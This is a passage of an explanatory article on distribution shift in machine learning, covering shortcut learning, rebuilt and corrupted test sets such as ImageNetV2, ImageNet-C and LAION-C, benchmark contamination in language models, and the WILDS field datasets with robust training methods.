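# Distribution shift failures in deployed machine learning: evidence and benchmarks

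## How a model can pass its test and fail in use

A machine learning model is a program that developers train on examples, each of which pairs an input (such as a photograph, patient record or sentence) with the right answer, or label. Standard training, which textbooks call empirical risk minimization, adjusts the model to make its average error on those examples as small as possible. People then use the model on new inputs, which often differ from the training examples because, say, a hospital has replaced its scanner or a company has started selling in another country. Such a difference between the training data and the data the model is later used on is called distribution shift. It can make the model far less accurate in use than it was on its test.

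That score usually comes from a held-out test. Developers shuffle the labelled data, set part of it aside (often a fifth), train on the rest, and count how often the model is right on the part they set aside. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. It exposes a model that has only memorized its training examples. But the score is a good estimate of later accuracy only if the later data come from the same distribution P(x, y), the probability of input x occurring together with label y. Shuffling ensures this for the held-out examples but not for data that arrive after release. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, treats a single shared distribution as the default assumption. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut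 Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that real-world settings rarely justify it. Researchers call data from the same source as the training data in-distribution, and data from a different source out-of-distribution.

### Which part of the distribution changes

The distribution splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

Covariate shift is a change in P(x), how often each input appears, while P(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. In an example from Dive into Deep Learning, a developer trains a classifier on photographs of cats and dogs, and then users give it cartoons. The cartoons look different from the photographs, but the correct labels are the same. Concept shift is a change in P(y|x). Names for soft drinks vary across the United States, so a system that learned "soda" in one region will give the wrong name for the same drink where people say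 "pop".

Under covariate shift, the old labels remain correct, so a developer can retrain on the old examples and give more weight to those that most resemble the new data. Each example's weight is the ratio of the new P(x) to the old one. This method fails for inputs that could never have occurred in training, because the ratio becomes infinite. Under concept shift, some of the old labels are now wrong, and the developer often has to collect new ones.

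No method works under every possible shift. Suppose the images stay the same, but the correct label for every cat changes from "cat" to "dog". Nobody could detect this change from unlabelled images, and no training procedure could have prepared a model for it. A claim that a model is robust to distribution shift therefore means little until someone specifies the shift.

### Domains and their weights

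In practice researchers often know where data came from better than they know which factor changed. A domain is one source of data, such as a hospital, a camera or a region. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, treat all data as a mixture of domains. Each domain d has its own distribution P_d, and the training data follow

P_train = Σ q_d P_d

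where the weight q_d is the share of domain d. The later data are another mixture, with other weights.

If the later domains are all new, so that each had a weight of zero in training, the task is domain generalization. An example is a tumour detector trained on slides from a few hospitals and used at another. If every later domain occurred in training and only the weights have changed, the change is a subpopulation shift. Many cases combine the two. In one WILDS dataset, a model must classify satellite images from later years than its training images (new domains) and do equally well in every region of the world, though some regions supplied far fewer images than others (new weights).

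These terms do not map one-to-one onto the previous ones. A new hospital may have older patients, which is covariate shift, or diagnose by different criteria, which is concept shift, and both may well happen at once.

### Shortcuts

A change in the data does harm only if the model's decision rule depends on whatever changed. Geirhos and colleagues explain why so many rules do by sorting decision rules into nested sets. The largest set holds every rule that turns an input into an answer, and most of these are useless. The next set holds the rules that fit the training data. Some of these are overfitted, meaning they work on the training examples but fail on held-out ones. A smaller set within it holds the rules that also pass an in-distribution test, including the rule the developers intended. A shortcut is a rule that passes the in-distribution test but fails out of distribution.

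One demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small, fully connected three-layer network learned to tell them apart and did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When position no longer matched shape, the network did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to use the object's position and ignore its shape.

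At least three rules would have solved the original task: look at the shape, look at the location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. No in-distribution test set, however large, can distinguish these rules, because they give the same answer on every picture the distribution can produce. Telling them apart requires pictures on which they disagree. For instance, if the objects vary in size, counting white pixels no longer works.

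This toy experiment cannot show how often the problem arises outside the laboratory. Geirhos and colleagues note that the outcome also depended on the network, because a convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in an image and so could not have taken this shortcut. They also grant that the choice of intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". Still, they find the same pattern in practical systems, including a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognize hospitals.

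A shortcut relies on a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. Some of these links exist in the world. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) gives the example of water birds, which do spend more time on water. Others come from the way people gathered the data. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a start-up that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease that affects older men. It took its sick samples from patients and its healthy ones from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormones or alcohol consumption, but it would have been useless in a clinic.

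Standard training does not steer a model away from such a rule, because it rewards low average error however the model achieves it. According to Steinmann and colleagues, training tends to settle on the shortcut if the shortcut is easier to learn or the relevant feature is noisier. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives an example for learners that choose the shortest rule consistent with the data. The intended task is to recognize strings made of a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s. If the training set contains only two such strings, a list of those two is shorter than the general rule, so the learner chooses the list.

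A model that relies on a shortcut can still work for years, however, provided that the shortcut's correlation with the label holds. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) analyzes a model with one stable feature and one shortcut feature. Training switches to the shortcut once its average correlation with the label exceeds a threshold γ, at which the stable rule and the shortcut rule are equally accurate. The switch lowers accuracy only if the correlation in the later data is below γ, and the model does worse than chance only if the correlation reverses its sign.

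Testers can detect shortcuts by using data in which the cue no longer predicts the label. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detectors that rely on text length, recommends testing on a second dataset because a random 80/20 split puts the shortcut equally into both parts. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) uses a similar approach for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In training, an irrelevant visual cue appears with a particular task, and the out-of-distribution test swaps the pairings. The study also counts how often the robot attempts the task that matches the cue instead of the one in the instruction, which distinguishes reliance on the shortcut from poor execution.

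### A worked example: cows on and off grass

In the star-and-moon experiment, the cue predicted the label perfectly. Real cues usually have exceptions, so the ordinary test includes evidence of the shortcut, but the average score obscures it. The standard example is cows, which image classifiers have failed to recognize on beaches. The figures in this example are invented.

Of 1,000 test photos of cows, 950 show grass and 50 do not. The model recognizes the cow in 98% of the photos with grass and in 40% of those without.

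| Share of photos with grass | Calculation | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (original test) | (931 + 20) / 1,000 | 95.1% | 40% |
| 50% | (98% + 40%) / 2 | 69% | 40% |

Both rows use the same model and the same two kinds of photo. Only the proportions of the two kinds changed, which makes this a subpopulation shift, and accuracy fell by 26 points. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group for which the model does worst, was 40% from the start. Overall accuracy can't fall below that for any mixture of these two groups. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) applies this kind of measure to 194 models that connect images with text.

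Worst-group accuracy helps only if someone thinks of the groups beforehand, which here means suspecting that the grass matters. The worst group is also often small. With 50 photos, sampling error alone would allow a true accuracy from about 26% to 54%.

Accuracy also depends on the cut-off between a positive and a negative answer, so many medical studies instead report AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

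### Harder data and unfamiliar data

A model may be less accurate on new data than on old because of distribution shift, or because the new data are harder for any model, including one trained on them. The same uncertainty applies to every new test set, such as the replication of ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition benchmark.

Koh and colleagues give an example in which a model must draw a box around every wheat head in a photograph of a field, which helps breeders estimate yields. The model scored 77.1% on new images from the regions in its training set and 51.2% on images from countries not in the training set, a drop of about 26 points. Some of that drop may not come from the shift, because wheat grows more densely in some places and crowded heads are harder to tell apart whatever the model was trained on.

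They address this by holding the evaluation data fixed and varying the training data. They added half of the images from the new countries to the training set, removing an equal number of old ones, and trained a new model on it. They then tested both models on the other half. The new model scored 63.3% and the original scored 49.6%, so unfamiliarity with the new countries accounts for 13.7 points, about half of the raw drop. The true effect could be somewhat larger, since the new model had to fit the old regions as well as the new ones.

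Results from individual sites show the two causes separately. On one set of images from Kansas, accuracy was 73.5% with local training images and 53.2% without them, so the model could handle those fields but did worse when they were unfamiliar. On one set from Maricopa, also in the United States, accuracy was 34.7% with local training images and 16.0% without them. Even the higher figure was low because the images had harsh contrast and wheat heads hidden under leaves. In Saskatoon, Canada, leaving out local training images changed accuracy by barely a percentage point.

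Sometimes the whole gap in performance has a cause other than distribution shift. Koh and colleagues also studied police stops in New York, using a model to predict whether a pedestrian suspected of carrying a weapon had one. Accuracy differed widely between racial groups and between locations. Training specifically on the groups with the worst results did not narrow the gaps, and Black and Hispanic pedestrians, for whom the model did worst, already made up more than 90% of the data. The researchers suspect that the records for those groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing, in which case more data of the same kind would not have helped.

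This kind of retraining requires many labelled examples from the new domain, and often there are only enough for a test. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a method for that case. In their example, a model that predicts whether a person has a job is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was developed, and 61% accurate in Maryland. They train a second classifier to predict which state a person comes from. The people it cannot classify with confidence form a shared population S, on which the two states can be compared fairly. R_W(x) and R_M(x) are the model's expected error on a person with features x in West Virginia and in Maryland, and E_W, E_M and E_S are averages over the people of West Virginia, Maryland and S. The drop in accuracy then splits exactly into three parts.

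| Source of the drop | Formula | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland has more of the people who were already hard to predict in West Virginia | E_S[R_W] − E_W[R_W] | Reweight the West Virginia data to resemble Maryland |
| Similar people have different chances of employment in the two states | E_S[R_M − R_W] | Collect labels in Maryland, or add features that explain the difference |
| Maryland has people who are rare or absent in the West Virginia data, and the model does badly on them | E_M[R_M] − E_S[R_M] | Survey those people and retrain |

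A developer can use the split to decide where to spend money, which a single figure of nine points does not allow. Unlike the wheat comparison, though, the split does not distinguish people who are new to this model from people who are hard for any model to predict, because nobody trains a model on Maryland data. Either could produce a large error on unfamiliar people.

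## Tests with newly collected or corrupted inputs

The wheat comparison needed labelled photographs from new countries. Researchers can also create a shift themselves, either by building a second test set in the same way as the first or by corrupting the images in the old one. Both methods can be used on existing models, so one study can cover dozens or hundreds of them.

### Rebuilding a test set

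By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same two public test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for about ten years. CIFAR-10 has tiny photographs of ten kinds of object, and ImageNet has larger photographs of 1,000 kinds. Developers often tuned their models to raise their scores on these test images, so a high score might have reflected the particular images more than general ability. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for each benchmark and ran existing models on it.

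The team copied the original procedures as closely as they could. The CIFAR-10 images came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures filed under search keywords. The team traced each CIFAR-10 image to its keyword and drew unused pictures from the same keywords in the same proportions. This mattered because the most common keyword for "airplane" was "stealth bomber". One author picked images the way the original student labellers had, a second checked them, and the team kept 2,000.

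To build ImageNetV2, a new test set for ImageNet, researchers searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded in a similar period to the originals. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, looked at grids of 48 pictures and ticked those that showed a named object. A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who ticked it. The researchers chose ten pictures per class, 10,000 in all, so that their selection frequencies matched those of the original images.

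Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Benchmark | Model | Original test | New test | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment (the best) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (the best) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
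| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The ranking of the models barely changed, however, and the ImageNet results lie close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

For ResNet-152, the linear fit predicts an accuracy of 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7% on the new test set, and the measured accuracy was 67.0%. Either test set would have led to much the same choice between these models, but the original would have understated the chosen model's error rate on the new images.

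### Overfitting or harder images

Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts. L is the model's error rate, S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the distributions they come from.

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The first bracket is adaptive overfitting, the effect of tuning models to the old test images. The second is the difference between the two distributions. The third is sampling error, which is about one point at most for 10,000 images and so cannot account for an 11-point drop.

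The slope of the line helps distinguish overfitting from a difference in distribution. If newer models had made their gains by fitting quirks of the old images, part of each gain would have disappeared on the new ones, and the slope would be below 1. It was 1.11 for ImageNet and 1.69 for CIFAR-10. But overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy on the new images by the same number of points would leave the slope unchanged, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

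A slope above 1 doesn't show that newer models cope better with change, either. A simple model by Recht and colleagues produces such a slope from harder images alone. Each image has a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each classifier has a skill s. The classifier's accuracy is then

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Raising μ lowers the value inside Φ by the same amount for every classifier, but this costs a classifier near 100% fewer points, because the curve is flat there. The CIFAR-10 scores fit this well. Subtracting 0.45 inside Φ takes 98.4% to 95.5%, exactly as measured, and takes 88.5% to 77.3%, against a measured 77.5%.

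The new ImageNet test images could easily have been harder or easier. Recht et al. (2019) built three test sets from the same pool of Flickr images, each with a different rule for selection frequency, and checked the labels in all three by hand.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
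| Take images at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Take the ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The 14-point spread is about as wide as the gap between the weakest and best networks developed after AlexNet. A detail of the labelling procedure therefore changed scores about as much as several years of model development did.

### Lucky coins and noisy ratings

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matched set was harder than the original, though it was meant to be equally easy. They explain why with an analogy in which coins in pile A always land heads and coins in pile B are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps those from pile B that landed heads every time. These coins have the same record as those in pile A, but they are still fair, so about half of their next flips will be tails.

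Only about ten workers rated each picture, so its measured selection frequency was partly luck. The Flickr pool probably contained many pictures that fitted their labels poorly, and some of these got high ratings by chance. An ImageNet picture with the same rating had already passed an earlier round of selection, so it was more likely to fit its label well. In a simplified version of the calculation, the finished set is a mix of ImageNet-like pictures and pictures from the unfiltered pool. The pool's share is (α + β)/(n + α + β), where n is the number of raters and α and β describe the spread of true selection frequencies in the pool. With α = β = 2 and ten raters, the share is 4/14, or 29%. More raters would reduce the share, but no finite number would bring it to zero.

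Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers rate each image again. The original images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, whereas the new ones had averaged 2 points higher in the first measurement. After correcting for the difference, they could not explain 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy. Two cruder corrections left 5.7 and 4.6 points unexplained, so the remainder depends on the statistical method, but it was less than half of the drop under all three.

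The correction also lowers the slope to 1.01 ± 0.09. Newer models therefore seem to keep their gains on new images, which is still evidence against serious overfitting. But the range now includes slopes slightly below 1, so mild overfitting is harder to rule out.

### How people do on the same images

If the new images are harder, we might expect people to do worse on them too. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) had five people study the 1,000 categories, including 118 dog breeds, and then label 1,000 images from each set in shuffled order. An answer counted as correct if it named anything valid in the picture.

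| Labeller | Original images | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| Best model tested | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Least accurate person | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Most accurate person | 97.3% | 96.5% |

On the new images, all five people scored within a point of their own result on the original images, while every model lost 5 to 8 points. The five were study authors, and three had previously reviewed labels for these images, though they then avoided the data for six months. Each person's score has a margin of error of one to two points, so the experiment could have missed a small human drop but is unlikely to have missed one as large as the models'. In an earlier CIFAR-10 experiment, Recht and colleagues gave nine graduate students the images that were hardest for models, and the students scored 0.8 points higher on the new images than on the original ones.

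This is compatible with the lucky-coin result. Selection frequency measures how often online workers accept a label for a picture. The new set has more pictures whose labels some workers rejected, and trained people still label these correctly while models fail more often. Engstrom and colleagues identified what had changed between the two sets, but that change, which people barely notice, still lowered the models' accuracy by about eight points.

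Scoring also accounts for some of the drop. A photograph labelled "desk" may also show a monitor and a mug, but the usual scoring method counts "monitor" as an error. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) found more than one valid label for about 48% of the new images and 16% of the old. When they accepted any valid label, the drop across 315 models shrank from 6–14 points to 0–11 points, and 78 models lost less than one point. However, different annotation projects labelled the two sets, and a project that accepts more labels will raise scores on its own set. Shankar and colleagues, who reviewed both sets themselves, also accepted any valid label and still found a drop for every model, perhaps partly because their 72 models were older.

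### Damaging the images on purpose

When a test set consists of new photographs, it is hard to tell how they differ from the originals. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, avoided this problem by altering the original ImageNet test images. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions at five levels of severity. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather effects such as snow, frost and fog, and digital faults such as pixelation and heavy JPEG compression. The models tested must not have trained on these corruptions.

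Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the score for each compares a model with AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning popular. For corruption c,

CE_c = (E_1,c + … + E_5,c) / (A_1,c + … + A_5,c)

where E_s,c is the model's error rate at severity s and A_s,c is AlexNet's. The mean over the 15 corruptions, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

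On clean images, ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network, cut the error rate from AlexNet's 43.5% to 23.9%, a reduction of 45%. Its mean corruption error was 76.7, a reduction of only 23%. Even this might reflect greater accuracy in general, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also report a relative corruption error, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing:

Relative CE_c = Σ (E_s,c − E_clean) / Σ (A_s,c − A_clean)

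In an invented example, an old model misclassifies 40% of clean images and 80% of foggy ones, while a new model misclassifies 20% and 62%. The new model's corruption error is 62/80, or 78%, which indicates an improvement. Its relative corruption error is 42/40, or 105%, because fog adds 42 points to its error rate and only 40 to the old model's. ResNet-50 also had a mean relative corruption error of 105%. It was more accurate than AlexNet on corrupted images, but corruption raised its error rate slightly more.

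Larger networks did better. ResNeXt-101, for example, had a mean corruption error of 62.2 and a relative mean corruption error of 80.1, so not all modern designs shared the weakness. The benchmark is limited because severe corruption can remove information that anyone would need to classify an image, and the study did not measure how well people did on the same images. Simulated fog also differs from the fog and glare that a driving system encounters on the road.

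### From artificial damage to natural change

Artificial corruptions are cheap to produce, and they would be very useful if models that withstand them also withstood changes nobody had designed. To test this, one has to separate robustness from plain accuracy, since a better model usually does better on every test set. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced effective robustness for this purpose:

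ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The researchers fit β to models without any special robustness training, and it gives the shifted accuracy those models reach at a given standard accuracy.

Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 80% on the original data to 75% on the shifted data, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. With the ImageNetV2 line above as β, the expected accuracies on the shifted data are 68.6% and 79.7%, so the first model's effective robustness is +6.4 points and the second's is −3.7. The second is still slightly more accurate on the shifted data, so a user who expects only shifted data should choose it. Because effective robustness can favor the less accurate model, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a technique brings to a given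 model. On short video clips, models trained to resist deliberately misleading pixel changes had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but this training made ResNet-50 models 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames.

The study evaluated 204 models in 213 test conditions. Robustness to artificial corruptions was a weak predictor of robustness on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.24. For deliberately misleading pixel changes, the correlation was −0.05. Most techniques meant to make models robust gave no benefit on the natural shifts.

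Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, and the benefit was small. In the best case, one model's accuracy dropped 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. A model trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points, but another, trained on 300 million images from a Google collection, had −0.2. Training on subsets of ImageNet with fewer images or classes lowered accuracy without affecting effective robustness. More data alone does not seem to improve effective robustness, though ImageNet may be too small to show an effect that appears only at larger scales.

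The result also depends on which natural shift is measured. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, training on artificially altered images gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Model rankings are also less stable on distant shifts like this one. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve models that had learned their features from unlabelled images. None moved more than three places between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but on sketches DINO fell from first to eighth and MoCo rose from third to first. The two were within a point on ImageNet, while on sketches MoCo scored 26.1% and DINO 19.2%.

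### When the corruptions are in the training data

Whether an image is out-of-distribution depends on what the model trained on. ImageNet-C was out-of-distribution for models trained only on clean ImageNet photographs. Many later models train on hundreds of millions of images from the web, including blurred, noisy and heavily compressed ones. These models do well on ImageNet-C, but Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that this may be because they trained on similar corruptions. The same doubt applies to good results on sketches and paintings.

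Their benchmark, named after the web-image collection LAION, uses six distortions that are unlikely to occur online:

- Mosaic replaces small tiles of the picture with other pictures of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts strips of the image and its colours.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as bent line segments.
- Geometric shapes covers it with overlapping figures.
- Stickers pastes on patches of other images.
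- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.

Each distortion in LAION-C has five levels of intensity, and the task has only 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people can take part. Li and colleagues measured the distance between the features of each benchmark and those of LAION images, and got about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. The 58 models they tested were, on average, much less accurate on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, and their accuracy varied more.

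Nineteen people completed a total of 11,400 trials of the same task in a darkened laboratory. Hendrycks and Dietterich had called the classifiers of 2019 "decidedly subhuman" on corrupted images, but on LAION-C the best models matched or beat the best people. Li's subjects saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and had two more seconds to answer, whereas Shankar's five labellers took a median of 26 seconds and could consult reference pictures. The LAION-C results therefore show that the best models can handle strange images at least as well as people can at a glance. They are weaker evidence about ordinary changes in photographs, because in 2020 performance on artificial corruptions poorly predicted performance on those changes.

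### Rebuilt tests for language models

Language models learn from enormous amounts of web text, which may include the test questions themselves. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) applied the design of Recht and colleagues to GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems. They had people write about a thousand new problems, called GSM1k, and matched them to the old ones on measures such as the number of steps and how often people solved them. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, though the strongest models of the time lost little. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems word for word tended to lose more, which suggests partial memorization.

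Competitions that set new problems every year provide new test sets without extra work. *MathArena* (Balunović et al., 2025) tested models on contests soon after they took place and found strong signs that problems from the 2024 AIME, an American contest for school students, had leaked into training data.

Leakage is different from the overfitting that Recht and colleagues looked for. The image models they tested had been tuned against the test for years but had mostly not trained on its images. The exceptions were about 800 CIFAR-10 test images (8%) that nearly duplicated training images. Most models classified almost all of these correctly, but this raised a typical model's overall score by only 0.6 points. A language model may have trained on a much larger share of a test, including the answers, and that share varies between models. The stable ranking on ImageNetV2 therefore does not guarantee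 that rankings of language models would also be stable.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, was for a time a standard test of coding ability. Epoch AI (*SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. Many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions, much as ImageNet's single labels cause a valid answer of "monitor" to be marked wrong. Leakage raises a model's score and faulty checks lower it, so readers cannot tell from the score alone whether it is too high or too low.

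## Benchmarks built from field data

The pneumonia detector that Geirhos and colleagues cite as a practical example of a shortcut learned to recognize hospitals from real patients' X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana. They trained classifiers on X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept the Indiana X-rays for external validation, or testing a finished model on data from a site that did not supply its training data. The table gives each model's AUROC.

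| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each model trained on data from a single hospital did worse at the other training hospital than at its own. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

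The model trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the mixed test set but a much lower one on either hospital's X-rays alone. Mixing made the task easier because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia and only 1.2% of the NIH ones did. In the mixed set, roughly 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of those without it came from the NIH. A rule that calls every Mount Sinai X-ray positive and every NIH X-ray negative therefore has an AUROC of (0.92 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues ranked patients by hospital alone and got 0.861.

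To exploit this, a network has to identify where an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do this, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would have done little to hide the source, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

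The network could recognize the hospital, so Zech and colleagues tested whether the pneumonia models used this information by varying how well the hospital predicted the disease. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the model scored 0.739 on the mixed test set and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The stronger shortcut raised the score on the mixed test set by 0.16 but did not improve the Indiana score. It is less certain that the shortcut made the model worse in Indiana, because the margins of error of the two scores there overlap.

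Training and testing at a single hospital does not remove the risk. A network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards without error, partly because the two used scanners from different manufacturers. The pneumonia rate was 32.8% in the emergency department and 41.1% in the inpatient wards, so a network could use the department as a cue for pneumonia.

### Ten datasets from practice

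WILDS extends this kind of test to many fields. Koh and colleagues worked with specialists to choose and adapt ten datasets, and set three conditions for each. The shift had to substantially reduce performance. The split between training and test data had to resemble a real use, such as installing a new wildlife camera. The training data had to come from several labelled domains, so a training method could learn what varies between them.

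The table shows the results of standard training. Scores are percentages, except for wealth, which is a correlation. The last column gives the source of each in-distribution score. The source differs between datasets because some had too few examples for a strict comparison.

| Task | Domain | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | In-distribution comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify animals in photos | Camera | 47.0 | 31.0 | New photos from the training cameras |
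| Detect tumour tissue | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | New patches from the training hospitals |
| Identify a cell's genetic treatment | Laboratory batch | 39.8 | 29.9 | Same test data, some of the new domains in training |
| Predict a molecule's activity | Molecular structure | 34.4 | 27.2 | Random split of all molecules |
| Find wheat heads | Field session | 63.3 | 49.6 | Same test data, some of the new domains in training |
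| Detect toxic comments | Demographic group mentioned | 92.2 | 56.0 | Average over all comments |
| Classify land use from satellites | Year and region | 48.6 | 32.3 | Same test data, some of the new domains in training |
| Estimate wealth from satellites | Country, urban or rural | 0.60 | 0.45 | Same test data, some of the new domains in training |
| Predict a review's star rating | Reviewer | 71.9 | 53.8 | Average over all reviewers |
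| Complete program code | Code repository | 75.4 | 67.9 | New code from the training repositories |

The tumour data consist of about 450,000 small patches from 50 slides of lymph-node tissue, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Koh and colleagues trained on three hospitals and used a fourth to decide when to stop training. They tested on the fifth, which they chose because its slides looked the most distinctive. Accuracy was 93.2% on held-out patches from the first three hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth and 70.3% at the fifth. The last figure is the average of ten training runs that differed only in their random seed, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Some runs did well at the fifth hospital, but a developer could not have identified them from the other four hospitals' data, so a successful external validation at one hospital is weak evidence about performance at the next.

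The accuracies of 93.2% and 70.3% were measured on slides from different hospitals, so the fifth hospital's slides might just have been harder. Koh and colleagues checked by moving one of its ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, which suggests that unfamiliarity with the hospital's slides accounted for at least half of the drop. Earlier research had traced most of the variation between these hospitals to differences in how they stain tissue.

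The wheat comparison, which tested a model trained on European fields on images from North America and Australia, needs no such check because it held the test images fixed. The cause of the drop is less clear. Growth stage does not seem to be the main cause, since the drop was similar for images of Kansas wheat at different stages.

The comment data test whether a classifier has learned a spurious correlation, such as treating any mention of Muslims as a sign of toxicity. Koh and colleagues divided the comments mentioning each of eight identities into toxic and non-toxic, which made 16 groups. Average accuracy was 92.2%, but accuracy on the worst group was 56.0%.

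This 36-point gap is the largest accuracy gap in the table, but it comes from one of the least controlled comparisons. That comparison sets the average over all comments against the worst group, and some groups may be harder for any model because human raters disagree more about them. Much of the gap also arose because toxic comments were a minority and the model missed many of them, whichever group they mentioned. When Koh and colleagues trained on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2%. Differences between identities remained even in models that balanced the two classes. One such model wrongly flagged 28% of the harmless comments that mentioned Black people and 7% of those that mentioned Christians.

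Shifts can also compound. In the land-use task, accuracy differed little between regions of the world on images from the training years, but a gap appeared on images from later years. Testing for each shift separately would have missed this gap.

### Training methods meant to help

Koh and colleagues tested three training methods that use the domain labels, which standard training ignores:

- CORAL penalizes a network if the means and covariances of its internal features differ between domains.
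- IRM, or invariant risk minimization, penalizes features for which each domain would need a different final classifier.
- Group DRO, or distributionally robust optimization, minimizes the error on whichever domain is currently worst.

Standard training minimizes Σ q_d L_d, where L_d is the average training loss on domain d and q_d is that domain's share of the data. Group DRO minimizes max L_d, so a small domain that barely affects the standard objective can determine the Group DRO objective.

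| Task (out-of-distribution score) | Standard training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in photos | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumour tissue | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
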